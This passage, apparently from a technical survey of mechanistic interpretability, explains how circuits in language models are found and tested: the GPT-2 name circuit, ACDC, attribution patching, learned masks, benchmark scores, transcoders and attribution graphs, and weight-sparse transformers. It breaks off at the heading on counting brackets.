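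Explaining one score does not fully explain an attention pattern, because the softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of all positions. For example, a head can attend to a name if there is one, and otherwise to the start of the text, by scoring names higher than the start. The start's score is the same in both cases, so an analyst has to examine the other positions to learn why the start gets little attention when there is a name.

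## Circuits and how they are found

A model rarely produces a behaviour through a single pathway. When GPT-2 small chooses between the names Mary and John, for example, several groups of attention heads pass signals to one another, so explaining the choice requires identifying which pathways work together. A *circuit* is a claim that a particular subgraph of the model's nodes and edges carries out the behaviour.

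A circuit is a stronger claim than a list of important components because it specifies how the components interact. Suppose patching shows that heads A, B and C all affect the answer. A may feed B, which feeds C, or all three may write to the logits separately. The list fits both cases, but an analyst who proposes a circuit must say which one holds. The behaviour should also survive when the analyst ablates everything outside the circuit. A, B and C may fail this test even though each of them matters, because they may depend on twenty other heads whose individual effects were too small to make the list.

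Many studies blur the distinction by choosing nodes and keeping every edge that leaves them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for circuits that copy a sequence. In this task, the model sees A B C D, later sees A B C, and has to produce D. Keeping all the outgoing edges of the chosen nodes, instead of only the edges that the search had selected, raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. An early head can have hundreds of outgoing edges, so a circuit that passes a test with all of them kept may use far more edges than its diagram shows.

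### Three tests for a circuit

Arora and colleagues evaluated their 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement by faithfulness, which is ideally 1, and completeness, which is ideally 0. Both scores use the fully ablated model as their zero point, because that model may still have a positive logit difference. If the logit difference is 4 for the whole model, 1 for the fully ablated model and 2.5 for the circuit alone, the circuit reaches 63% of the whole model's logit difference. Its faithfulness is only 0.5, however, because it recovers 1.5 of the 3 points lost to full ablation.

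Both scores are needed because components can be redundant. Suppose a model has two identical heads, either of which is enough to produce a logit difference of 4, and removing both reduces it to 0. A circuit with only one of these heads has a faithfulness of 1. But when that head is removed from the model, the other still produces the full logit difference, so the completeness score is also 1, as bad as for a circuit unrelated to the task. Only a circuit with both heads has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness score of 0.

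Wang and colleagues set a stricter standard in their study of the Mary-and-John sentences. For every subset K of the circuit, removing K from both the circuit and the whole model should leave the two performing about equally. That is, |m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)| should be small, where m is the average logit difference, C is the circuit and M is the whole model. The normalised completeness score covers only the case where K is the entire circuit. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can only sample them.

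*Minimality* means that the circuit contains no unnecessary nodes. For each node v, Wang and colleagues tested this by looking for a set K of other nodes such that removing v *after* K changes the logit difference. Removing one node at a time isn't enough, because removing either of the twin heads alone from the circuit above changes nothing. But once one twin is removed, removing the other lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0, so both belong in the circuit.

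### Setting up the search

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a routine that most manual studies share. The researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset that elicits it and a metric. They decide how finely to divide the model into a graph, then patch repeatedly to find and discard the parts that have little effect on the metric. They then work out what the remaining parts do. The best-known example is the study of sentences about Mary and John.

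Wang and colleagues chose this behaviour because it occurs in real English and has an obvious solution, which is to pick the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. They used the same templates to make comparison sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". These sentences have no single right answer because no name repeats.

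The comparison sentences determine what the study can find. One name always occurs twice in the original sentences. If the researchers had used averages over those sentences for their ablations, information about the repetition would have survived, and heads that detect it might have looked useless. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give another example in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. If the second prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a different task from choosing between Mary and John. Good pairs are also hard to make, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, describes this as the practical bottleneck that has largely limited circuit discovery to a standard set of tasks.

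Wang and colleagues treated each attention head at each token position as one node. They left the MLP layers running normally, which limits what the circuit explains.

### Tracing the name circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues used path patching to look for heads with a direct effect on the logits. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 clearly favoured the right name. These heads attended from the final "to" to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, the researchers took the residual stream at the position of a name, passed it through the head's OV matrix as if the head attended only there, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. It was in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads *name-mover heads*. Two other heads lowered the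 logit of the name they attended to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these *negative name movers* hedge the prediction, which would reduce the model's loss when it is wrong.

The researchers also wanted to know why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. Since "Mary" comes early in the sentence, its key can't contain much information about the task, so they looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries. They found four in layers 7 and 8. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John", so these heads normally reduce attention to John. Wang and colleagues called them *S-inhibition heads*, where S stands for the subject. The heads send two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for its position. In test sentences where the two signals conflicted, both had an effect, but the position signal had a larger one.

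The inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so they must get the position of the first one from somewhere else. Path patching into their values led to two groups of heads at the second "John". One group attends to the first "John", and the other, made up of induction heads, attends to the word after it. When the researchers patched both groups with outputs from sentences where the position signal was different, they reproduced at least 88% of the damage from patching the inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions reproduced less than 8%. Induction heads normally help to continue a repeated sequence, but here they signal a position in the sentence.

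| Heads | Active at | Attend to | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | the word after the first "John" | the first "John" | record which name came before |
| Duplicate-token | the second "John" | the first "John" | pass on where the name occurred before |
| Induction | the second "John" | the word after the first "John" | pass on the same position |
| S-inhibition | the final "to" | the second "John" | steer the name movers away from John |
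| Name-mover | the final "to" | "Mary" | raise the logit of Mary |
| Negative name-mover | the final "to" | "Mary" | lower the logit of Mary |
| Backup name-mover | the final "to" | varies from head to head | copy Mary if the name movers are gone |

The researchers did not expect to find the heads in the last row. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added the eight strongest of these backups to the circuit. They suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

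The proposed algorithm for the circuit has three steps: find all the names so far (Mary, John, John), discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repetition, the inhibition heads discard the repeated name, and the name movers output the remaining one.

### How the name circuit scored

With everything else ablated, the circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the model's performance. Every node passed the minimality test, although some had an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference.

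Completeness was harder to establish. When the researchers removed random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model, the two still had similar logit differences. But when they searched for subsets whose removal would make the two differ most, they found some that produced a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning. The model therefore has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

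Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, so faithfulness alone would have favored it. The test with random subsets showed that the simpler circuit was missing heads, because removing the heads it did include hurt the circuit much more than the model.

The best evidence that the account applies beyond the templates comes from testing a prediction. If the model finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tried passages that introduced John and Mary together, mentioned Mary again in a separate sentence, and ended just before naming the person John gave something to. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra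 sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. The account also doesn't fully cover them, because the inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well, which never happens in the original templates.

The study's largest gap is that it did not explain the MLP layers, which the 26 heads need to do the task. The model could still do the task when any one MLP layer after the first was removed, but not when every MLP layer after the first was removed.

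### Pruning edge by edge

Conmy and colleagues automated the slowest part of the routine, the search for the subgraph. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), compares the graph's predictions with the model's as the graph shrinks. It does this using the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is 0 when they are identical.

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompts and save all activations.
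2. Start at the output node. Take one incoming edge and replace the signal on it with the saved value.
3. If this raises the KL divergence by less than a chosen threshold, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Test the node's other incoming edges, then repeat for every earlier node.

With a threshold of 0.01, the algorithm deletes an edge if removing it raises the divergence from 0.020 to 0.024, but keeps an edge if removing it would raise the divergence from 0.024 to 0.060. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

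One test case was how GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where it assigns higher probability to 18 or more. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. An earlier manual study had found all 68, and they covered all five types of component in that study's circuit. This is a good result, but the test relies on the earlier study being correct. If the manual circuit omits something, an algorithm that finds it scores worse.

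ACDC handles redundancy badly because it never reconsiders a deletion. Given the twin heads, it would delete whichever it tests first, since the other compensates, and then keep the second. The resulting circuit would be faithful but incomplete, and which head it included would depend on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues found one case where the order affected their results. The results also depended on what ACDC replaced signals with. On two tiny transformers that implement a known program, it recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros but did poorly with values from contrasting inputs.

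### Estimating effects from gradients

ACDC needs roughly one run of the model for each edge, on every batch of prompts. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once. The exact effect of patching a node n is the change in m when n takes its value from the contrasting prompt x′ instead of the original prompt x. The estimate is

score(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂m/∂n

where the gradient ∂m/∂n comes from the run on x. The gradient says how fast m changes when n moves slightly, and the formula assumes that the rate stays the same all the way to n(x′). One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass give the scores of all nodes. In the edge version, *edge attribution patching*, the analyst multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input, then keeps the edges with the highest scores.

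The assumption fails when the slope changes between the original and patched values. Suppose m = ReLU(n − 1), with n equal to 0 on the original prompt and 4 on the other. Patching n raises m from 0 to 3, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. *Integrated gradients* reduce the error by averaging the slope at several points between the two values. With five points, at 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4, the slopes are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The average is 0.8 and the estimate is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, close to the true change of 3.

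Mueller and colleagues describe two ways to apply this to a transformer. One moves the input embeddings from one prompt to the other, typically in five steps, so it takes about five times as much compute as plain attribution patching. The other moves the activations of one layer at a time, which multiplies the compute again by the number of layers.

*Relevance patching*, or RelP, also needs little computation, but it changes the backward pass used in attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient computed by treating some nonlinear factors as constants: the scale in layer normalisation, the attention weights, and the factor by which an activation function shrinks its input. Where a gated MLP multiplies two signals, the method gives half the credit to each. *RelP* compares the estimates with exact patching on 100 pairs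 of Mary-and-John prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the exact effects, compared with 0.006 for plain attribution patching.

RelP treats attention weights as constant, so it misses effects that come from changes in those weights. The inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work by changing the name movers' queries, which affects the output only through the attention weights. A high correlation for MLP outputs therefore doesn't guarantee that RelP will find such heads.

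The errors of plain attribution patching also follow patterns, so they can be corrected. In a GPT-2 example from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and a component that the gradient misjudged on some prompts tended to be misjudged the same way on others. Zhang and colleagues patch a small sample of components exactly, take the median error, and add it to the estimates for the rest. On single prompts in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. Over many prompts of a factual task, corrections from a few measured prompts cut the error in the average effects by 75–79%. They point out that accurate scores for single components still don't guarantee a faithful circuit, because a circuit depends on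 what happens when many components change together.

### Learning which parts to keep

A *learned mask* addresses this by changing many components in every trial. Each component gets a number α between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

α × (its normal output) + (1 − α) × (its output on the contrasting prompt)

Gradient descent then adjusts the α values to preserve the model's behaviour, with a penalty that pushes as many as possible towards 0. After training, the researcher rounds each value to 0 or 1. Training is unstable, the penalty needs careful tuning, and each circuit size requires a separate training run.

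*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) removed the penalty. At each training step, the method draws a random budget k and makes the α values add up to k, so training evaluates each component's usefulness in circuits of every size. One run produces a single ranking, and the top 10, 100 or 1,000 components form nested circuits. Two older mask methods, trained separately at many sizes, used about 50 times as much computation and performed worse.

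| Method | How it judges a component | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | replaces it alone | one forward pass per component and prompt |
| ACDC | replaces it after earlier deletions | about one forward pass per edge and prompt |
| Attribution patching | slope at the original prompt | two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt |
| Integrated gradients | average slope between two prompts | about five times as much, or five times per layer |
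| RelP | slope with some factors held constant | same as attribution patching |
| Learned masks | trains all the α values together | often thousands of training steps |

The method in the last row takes less compute than it appears to. If each training step uses one pair of prompts, 5,000 steps need about as many backward passes as five-point integrated gradients on 1,000 pairs.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, also train on sets of components, but their method, JuntaLearner, patches the set itself instead of everything outside it. It starts with large sets, favours those whose removal does the most damage, and gradually shrinks them. They wanted to address the problem of backup heads. When they patched each group of heads in GPT-2 small in the ordinary way, the backup name movers had an effect of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14, because the backups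 hid the loss of the name movers. When they held later heads at their original values to prevent them from compensating, the effect was 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the name movers.

Across 15 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner with one fixed setting per model averaged 0.65 on necessity, compared with 0.64 for exact patching of one head at a time. Both averaged 0.59 on faithfulness. Backups can badly distort the ranking in a particular circuit, but correcting for interactions did little for these average scores. The gain in speed was clearer, but only on Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model, where training took 14–16 minutes on the slowest task and exact patching took 97. Exact patching was faster on the two smaller models.

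### The benchmark and its leaders

Before 2025, each new method came with its own tests. Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark standardized the tasks, prompt pairs and metrics, and kept some test data private. Its circuit track tests methods on four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and four kinds of task: the Mary-and-John sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions.

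Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers used "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted to find the parts that help the model do a task, while others wanted every part that affects the outcome, including those that hurt. The benchmark has a score for each goal, and both scores use circuits with 0.1% to 100% of the edges. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so 0 is best. If circuits of every size had a faithfulness of 2, meaning twice the model's normalised logit difference, CPR would be 2 and CMD would be 1.

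In the first round, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients on the inputs did best on average. The results for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small include later entries from Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a competition on the same benchmark:

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 0.02 |
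| Edge attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.03 |
| The same, with mean ablation in the search | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| With integrated gradients on the inputs | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| Average of four methods (2025) | 2.43 | 0.03 |

A CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 must come from different circuits. CPR is a set of circuits' average faithfulness, and CMD is the average distance between their faithfulness and the full model's value of 1, so circuits with a CMD of 0.03 can have a CPR of at most 1.03. Researchers can get two families of circuits from one set of edge scores by ranking the edges by signed score or by absolute value. Ranking by signed score leaves out components such as the negative name movers, so the resulting circuit predicts Mary more strongly than the full model does.

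Exact patching can do worse than the gradient methods that approximate it. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, its CMD was 0.49, compared with 0.02 for integrated gradients and 0.72 for random circuits. Exact patching is so slow that Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples. It also tests each edge alone, and the results may not predict well what happens when thousands of edges change together.

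The 2025 competition produced modest gains. Mondorf and colleagues (2025) produced the four-method average in the table. Nikankin and colleagues (2025) noticed that an edge could help on some prompts and hurt on others, so they recomputed each edge's score on random resamples of the data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. Their method had some of the best CMD scores.

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that RelP was the best attribution method on the benchmark. By September, *Matryoshka attribution* led the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. An average of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer over five times as strongly as the full model does, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that this overshooting explains most of the lead. In their comparison over 12 combinations of model and task, the circuits released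 by the Matryoshka team had an average CMD of about 0.92, against about 0.24 for JuntaLearner's. Random circuits in the original benchmark scored between 0.68 and 0.75. The comparison is a little unfair because the Matryoshka circuits came from training that maximised the logit difference. But it shows that the method finds which parts to silence to make a model favour the right answer more strongly, which is useful for controlling the model but a poor guide to how it normally produces its answers.

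### How the analyst's choices change the score

The type of ablation can matter more than the search method. In the table above, switching from contrasting prompts to averages raised the CMD of edge attribution patching from 0.03 to 0.29, a much larger difference than any between the leading methods. But the benchmark also evaluates circuits with contrasting prompts, which gives an advantage to methods that search with them. Mueller and colleagues provide a check on this with a small model they trained to contain a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task. On this model, they measure how well each method's scores separate the circuit's edges from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Edge attribution patching scored 0.78 with averages and 0.73 with contrasting prompts, the method with the best overall faithfulness scored 0.71, and exact patching scored 0.28, worse than chance. The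 ranking by faithfulness doesn't hold on this model, which is only one case but one of the few where the right answer is known.

Which circuits score higher can also depend on how scores are summarised across circuit sizes. CPR and CMD give equal weight to each percentage point of circuit size, so half the score comes from circuits with more than half of the edges, even though the aim is to find small circuits. *Matryoshka attribution* notes that even a random ranking gets about 0.25 of CPR from that half, because any circuit becomes faithful once it includes nearly everything. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare two sets of circuits for verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. The first recovers the behaviour from the smallest sizes onward, while the second recovers nothing until it contains about 1% of the components, and then overshoots. The second set has the higher CPR, 1.01 to 0.94, but the first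 scores higher, 0.76 to 0.59, when small circuits are given more weight.

Averages over prompts can hide failures. If the model's logit difference is 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's is 8 on one and 0 on the other, average faithfulness is perfect although the circuit is wrong on both. Bayat Makou and colleagues credit Miller and colleagues (2024) with showing that average scores can hide such failures and that faithfulness depends on how the researcher ablates. They also cite uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), who found that the name circuit fails systematically on some harmless inputs. Prompt format can matter too. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), one circuit scored 0.77 on the sentence format it came from and 0.18 on another.

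One remedy, used by Li and Subramani, is to extract a separate circuit for each prompt, made up of the top few per cent of nodes, and then keep the nodes that appear in a large enough share of these circuits. A 90% threshold excludes a node that matters enormously on only five prompts out of 100, even though that node could dominate an average. The analyst also has to choose and report this threshold.

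A circuit can pass all these tests and still not be specific to its task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculate a specificity score by taking the share of the behaviour lost when the circuit is removed (1 minus the normalised completeness score) and subtracting the average damage to other tasks. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads found by integrated gradients disrupted four of five tasks about as much as removing those found by the best methods. But the specificity score was negative on three of the five, meaning that the removal damaged other tasks more than the target. The method kept choosing the same general-purpose heads. Similarly, disabling a transistor in an adder on the 6502 processor stopped some games, though the transistor was not specific to any of them.

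Few circuits meet every standard. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Shi and colleagues (2024), among others, as finding that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity. In their own experiments, Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that repeated searches of one model on one task returned different sets of edges.

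## Replacement models and sparse networks

An analyst who has found the 200 neurons that control a verb still has to describe what each one does. If the neurons are hard to describe, the circuit explains little. Some researchers address this problem by building a *replacement model*, a more interpretable stand-in for a trained network, and tracing circuits in it. Others train new networks under constraints that make the parts easier to interpret.

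### Transcoders

An SAE rewrites activations as a few features, but it doesn't describe how the features at one layer produce those at the next, because there is a nonlinear MLP layer in between. A *transcoder* is a second network trained to predict the MLP layer's output from its input, using many features of which only a few are active at each token. Each feature reads from one direction in the residual stream and, if the value it reads exceeds a threshold, writes along another. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined transcoders with SAEs in GPT-2 small, which made the model's computation graph strictly linear except for the choice of where each head attends.

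Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature can write to the output of its own MLP layer and of every later one:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), for k from 1 to ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) lists the feature activations there, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise returns zero. For example, suppose a first-layer feature has an activation of 2, and its decoder vectors are (1, 0) for layer 1 and (0, 0.5) for layer 2. The feature then adds (2, 0) to ŷ(1) and (0, 1) to ŷ(2). Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a penalty on active features.

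Cross-layer transcoders shorten circuits because their features can write to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features in the first layer. In one pair of graphs for the same prompt, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps long with the separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder.

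The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active at each token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. A transcoder with 10 million features for a smaller 18-layer research model has an error of 11.5%. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers in the smaller model, its most likely next token matched the original's half the time. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match would probably be better on easier tokens. The replacement model still differs from the original too often to be used on its own, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt.

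### Building an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* is a map of how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it in six steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, save its attention patterns and normalisation scales, and hold both fixed from then on.
2. Replace each MLP layer with the transcoder's features. At every layer and token position, add an *error node* that supplies the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one.
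3. Calculate the strength of each edge as the source's activation times the virtual weight from source to target, including routes through the fixed attention heads.
4. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
5. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand into *supernodes*.
6. Change the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

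If the real MLP output is (3, 1) and the transcoder predicts (2.5, 1.2), the error node adds (0.5, −0.2). These corrections make the replacement model's output on the prompt identical to the original model's. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so an analyst can't trace them further back.

With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to each feature is simply the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 3 from a "Dallas" feature, 0.5 from the word "state" and 0.5 from an error node. Its total input is 4, and "Dallas" accounts for 75% of it. If "Texas" in turn accounts for 40% of the input to the logit for "Austin", and "Dallas" accounts for another 10% directly, the total influence of "Dallas" on that logit is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.4. For a whole graph, the sum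 over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A holds the share of each node's input that comes from each other node, ignoring signs. Pruning uses these totals. On one prompt, reducing the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered the share of important inputs that it accounted for from 87% to 70%.

In May 2025, Anthropic released software for building such graphs on open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). A joint report on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, describes replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

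### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

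In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general. This group and the Texas features then raised the score of "Austin", partly through features that promote that word specifically. The graph also had direct positive edges from Dallas features to Austin features, so the model combines the two-step route with a shortcut.

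Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation. They had labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but left the "say a capital" group largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" group made the model name things that were not capitals.

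They then took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the intermediate step, because if the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, we would not expect swapping the states to produce the new state's capital. Some swaps with places that aren't US states also worked but needed a stronger intervention, so those features may fit the circuit less well.

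### The same circuit in neurons

Arora and colleagues repeated the example without a transcoder, using the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They attributed the sum of the five highest logits to individual neurons and kept those that contributed at least 0.5% of it. After they had excluded 12 neurons by hand, 257 met this threshold on the Dallas question. They sorted 23 with especially meaningful descriptions into six groups that had also appeared in Claude: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

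Scaling the activations of one group of neurons at a time changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When the Texas neurons were suppressed, the model still named state capitals, but of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas, in a majority of the 50 questions in the dataset.

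The same intermediate step appeared in two models and with two kinds of unit, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of the transcoder. The resemblance between the diagrams is weaker evidence, because Arora and colleagues already knew which groups to look for, kept only 9% of the neurons they had traced, and chose a steering strength for each group. The group names also describe some neurons poorly. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron is related to words ending in "un".

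The study also makes it less clear that circuit tracing needs a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoder features did better than neurons on all their measures, but they had set every weakly active neuron to zero. Arora and colleagues object that nobody had made the obvious comparison by applying the same tracing method to ordinary neurons.

### What attribution graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. When the method works, an experienced user can often see the key mechanism within ten minutes and the overall picture within an hour or two, not counting follow-up tests.

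One unexpected finding was that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes considers possible rhymes before it starts a line. The researchers had assumed that it chose a rhyme only when it reached the end. For a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". The researchers found such features in about half the poems they examined. Someone who tests only hypotheses chosen in advance could easily miss this, which is a good argument for bottom-up exploration.

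Attention causes many of the failures. In one test, the model had to choose the year the Second World War ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945 but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that depended on where the heads attended. Later work on attention scores by Kamath and colleagues addresses this gap.

Error nodes can also hide the important part of a computation. In one example, the model refused a request, written in scrambled capital letters, for a password-stealing program. The researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes.

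Some explanations depend on inactive features, which attribution graphs leave out by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for "can't answer" are active unless features for a familiar name suppress them. Finding this circuit required comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented "Michael Batkin".

Features can be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The labels researchers give features can also be wrong, even in arithmetic, where they can check every input. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature was for sums that end in 5, but it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9.

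### Whether the stand-in works like the original

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs using a different method from the layer's own. The two XOR networks described earlier give the same outputs on all four inputs, but one counts and the other takes differences. A replacement trained only on those inputs could learn either method, regardless of which the original used. Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement *mechanistically faithful* to the extent that it uses the same method as the original, and they test this by changing something inside both models and comparing the effects.

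The results are good over short distances. The influence that a graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement). The differences compounded over later layers, and the predicted size of an effect could become badly wrong. One likely reason is that the replacement model keeps its normalisation scales fixed, while the original adjusts them. Larger transcoders reconstructed activations better but showed signs of being slightly less faithful.

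The Copenhagen prompt shows how a simpler graph can mislead. With separate transcoders for each layer, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other through later layers. The graph built with cross-layer transcoders hides any such exchange because it assigns the whole effect to features in the first layer.

Interventions in the original model are therefore essential, but some of their results are stronger evidence than others. Lindsey and colleagues hold the changed values in place up to a chosen layer. Within that range, direct effects on other features match the graph by construction, so the match is not evidence that the graph is correct. Changes in the model's answer are better evidence because they show that the Texas features matter to the answer. However, the interventions usually change whole groups of features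 at once, and the researchers typically report the layer with the largest effect. These results can therefore support a graph's broad outline even if many of its individual edges are wrong.

### Training a network with few weights

Training a network to be interpretable from the start means that the circuits researchers find belong to the model itself, not to a stand-in. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code at OpenAI. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many units.

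The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they used a learned mask to find the smallest set of nodes that reached a fixed loss when every other node was set to its average over the training data. The circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code about equally well. Removing a circuit's few nodes from the intact network badly damaged its performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

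### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Gao and colleagues count very finely, so a single neuron with one input and one output already makes three nodes and two edges. The circuit works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
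2. In a later attention layer, a head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value. It therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Suppose the text is `print("hi there`, the detector adds 6 to the attention score at the opening mark, and all other scores are 0:

| Token | Detector | Type | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
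| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |
| `("` | 1 | 1 | 0.993 |
| `hi` | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |
| `there` | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |

The head outputs 0.993 × 1, or about 1, which raises the score of a double quotation mark. If the string had opened with a single quotation mark, the type would be −1 and the output would be about −1.

One can almost read the algorithm directly from this circuit's graph. But the circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in the training data, so even here the explanation covers only part of what the components do.

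### Counting brackets

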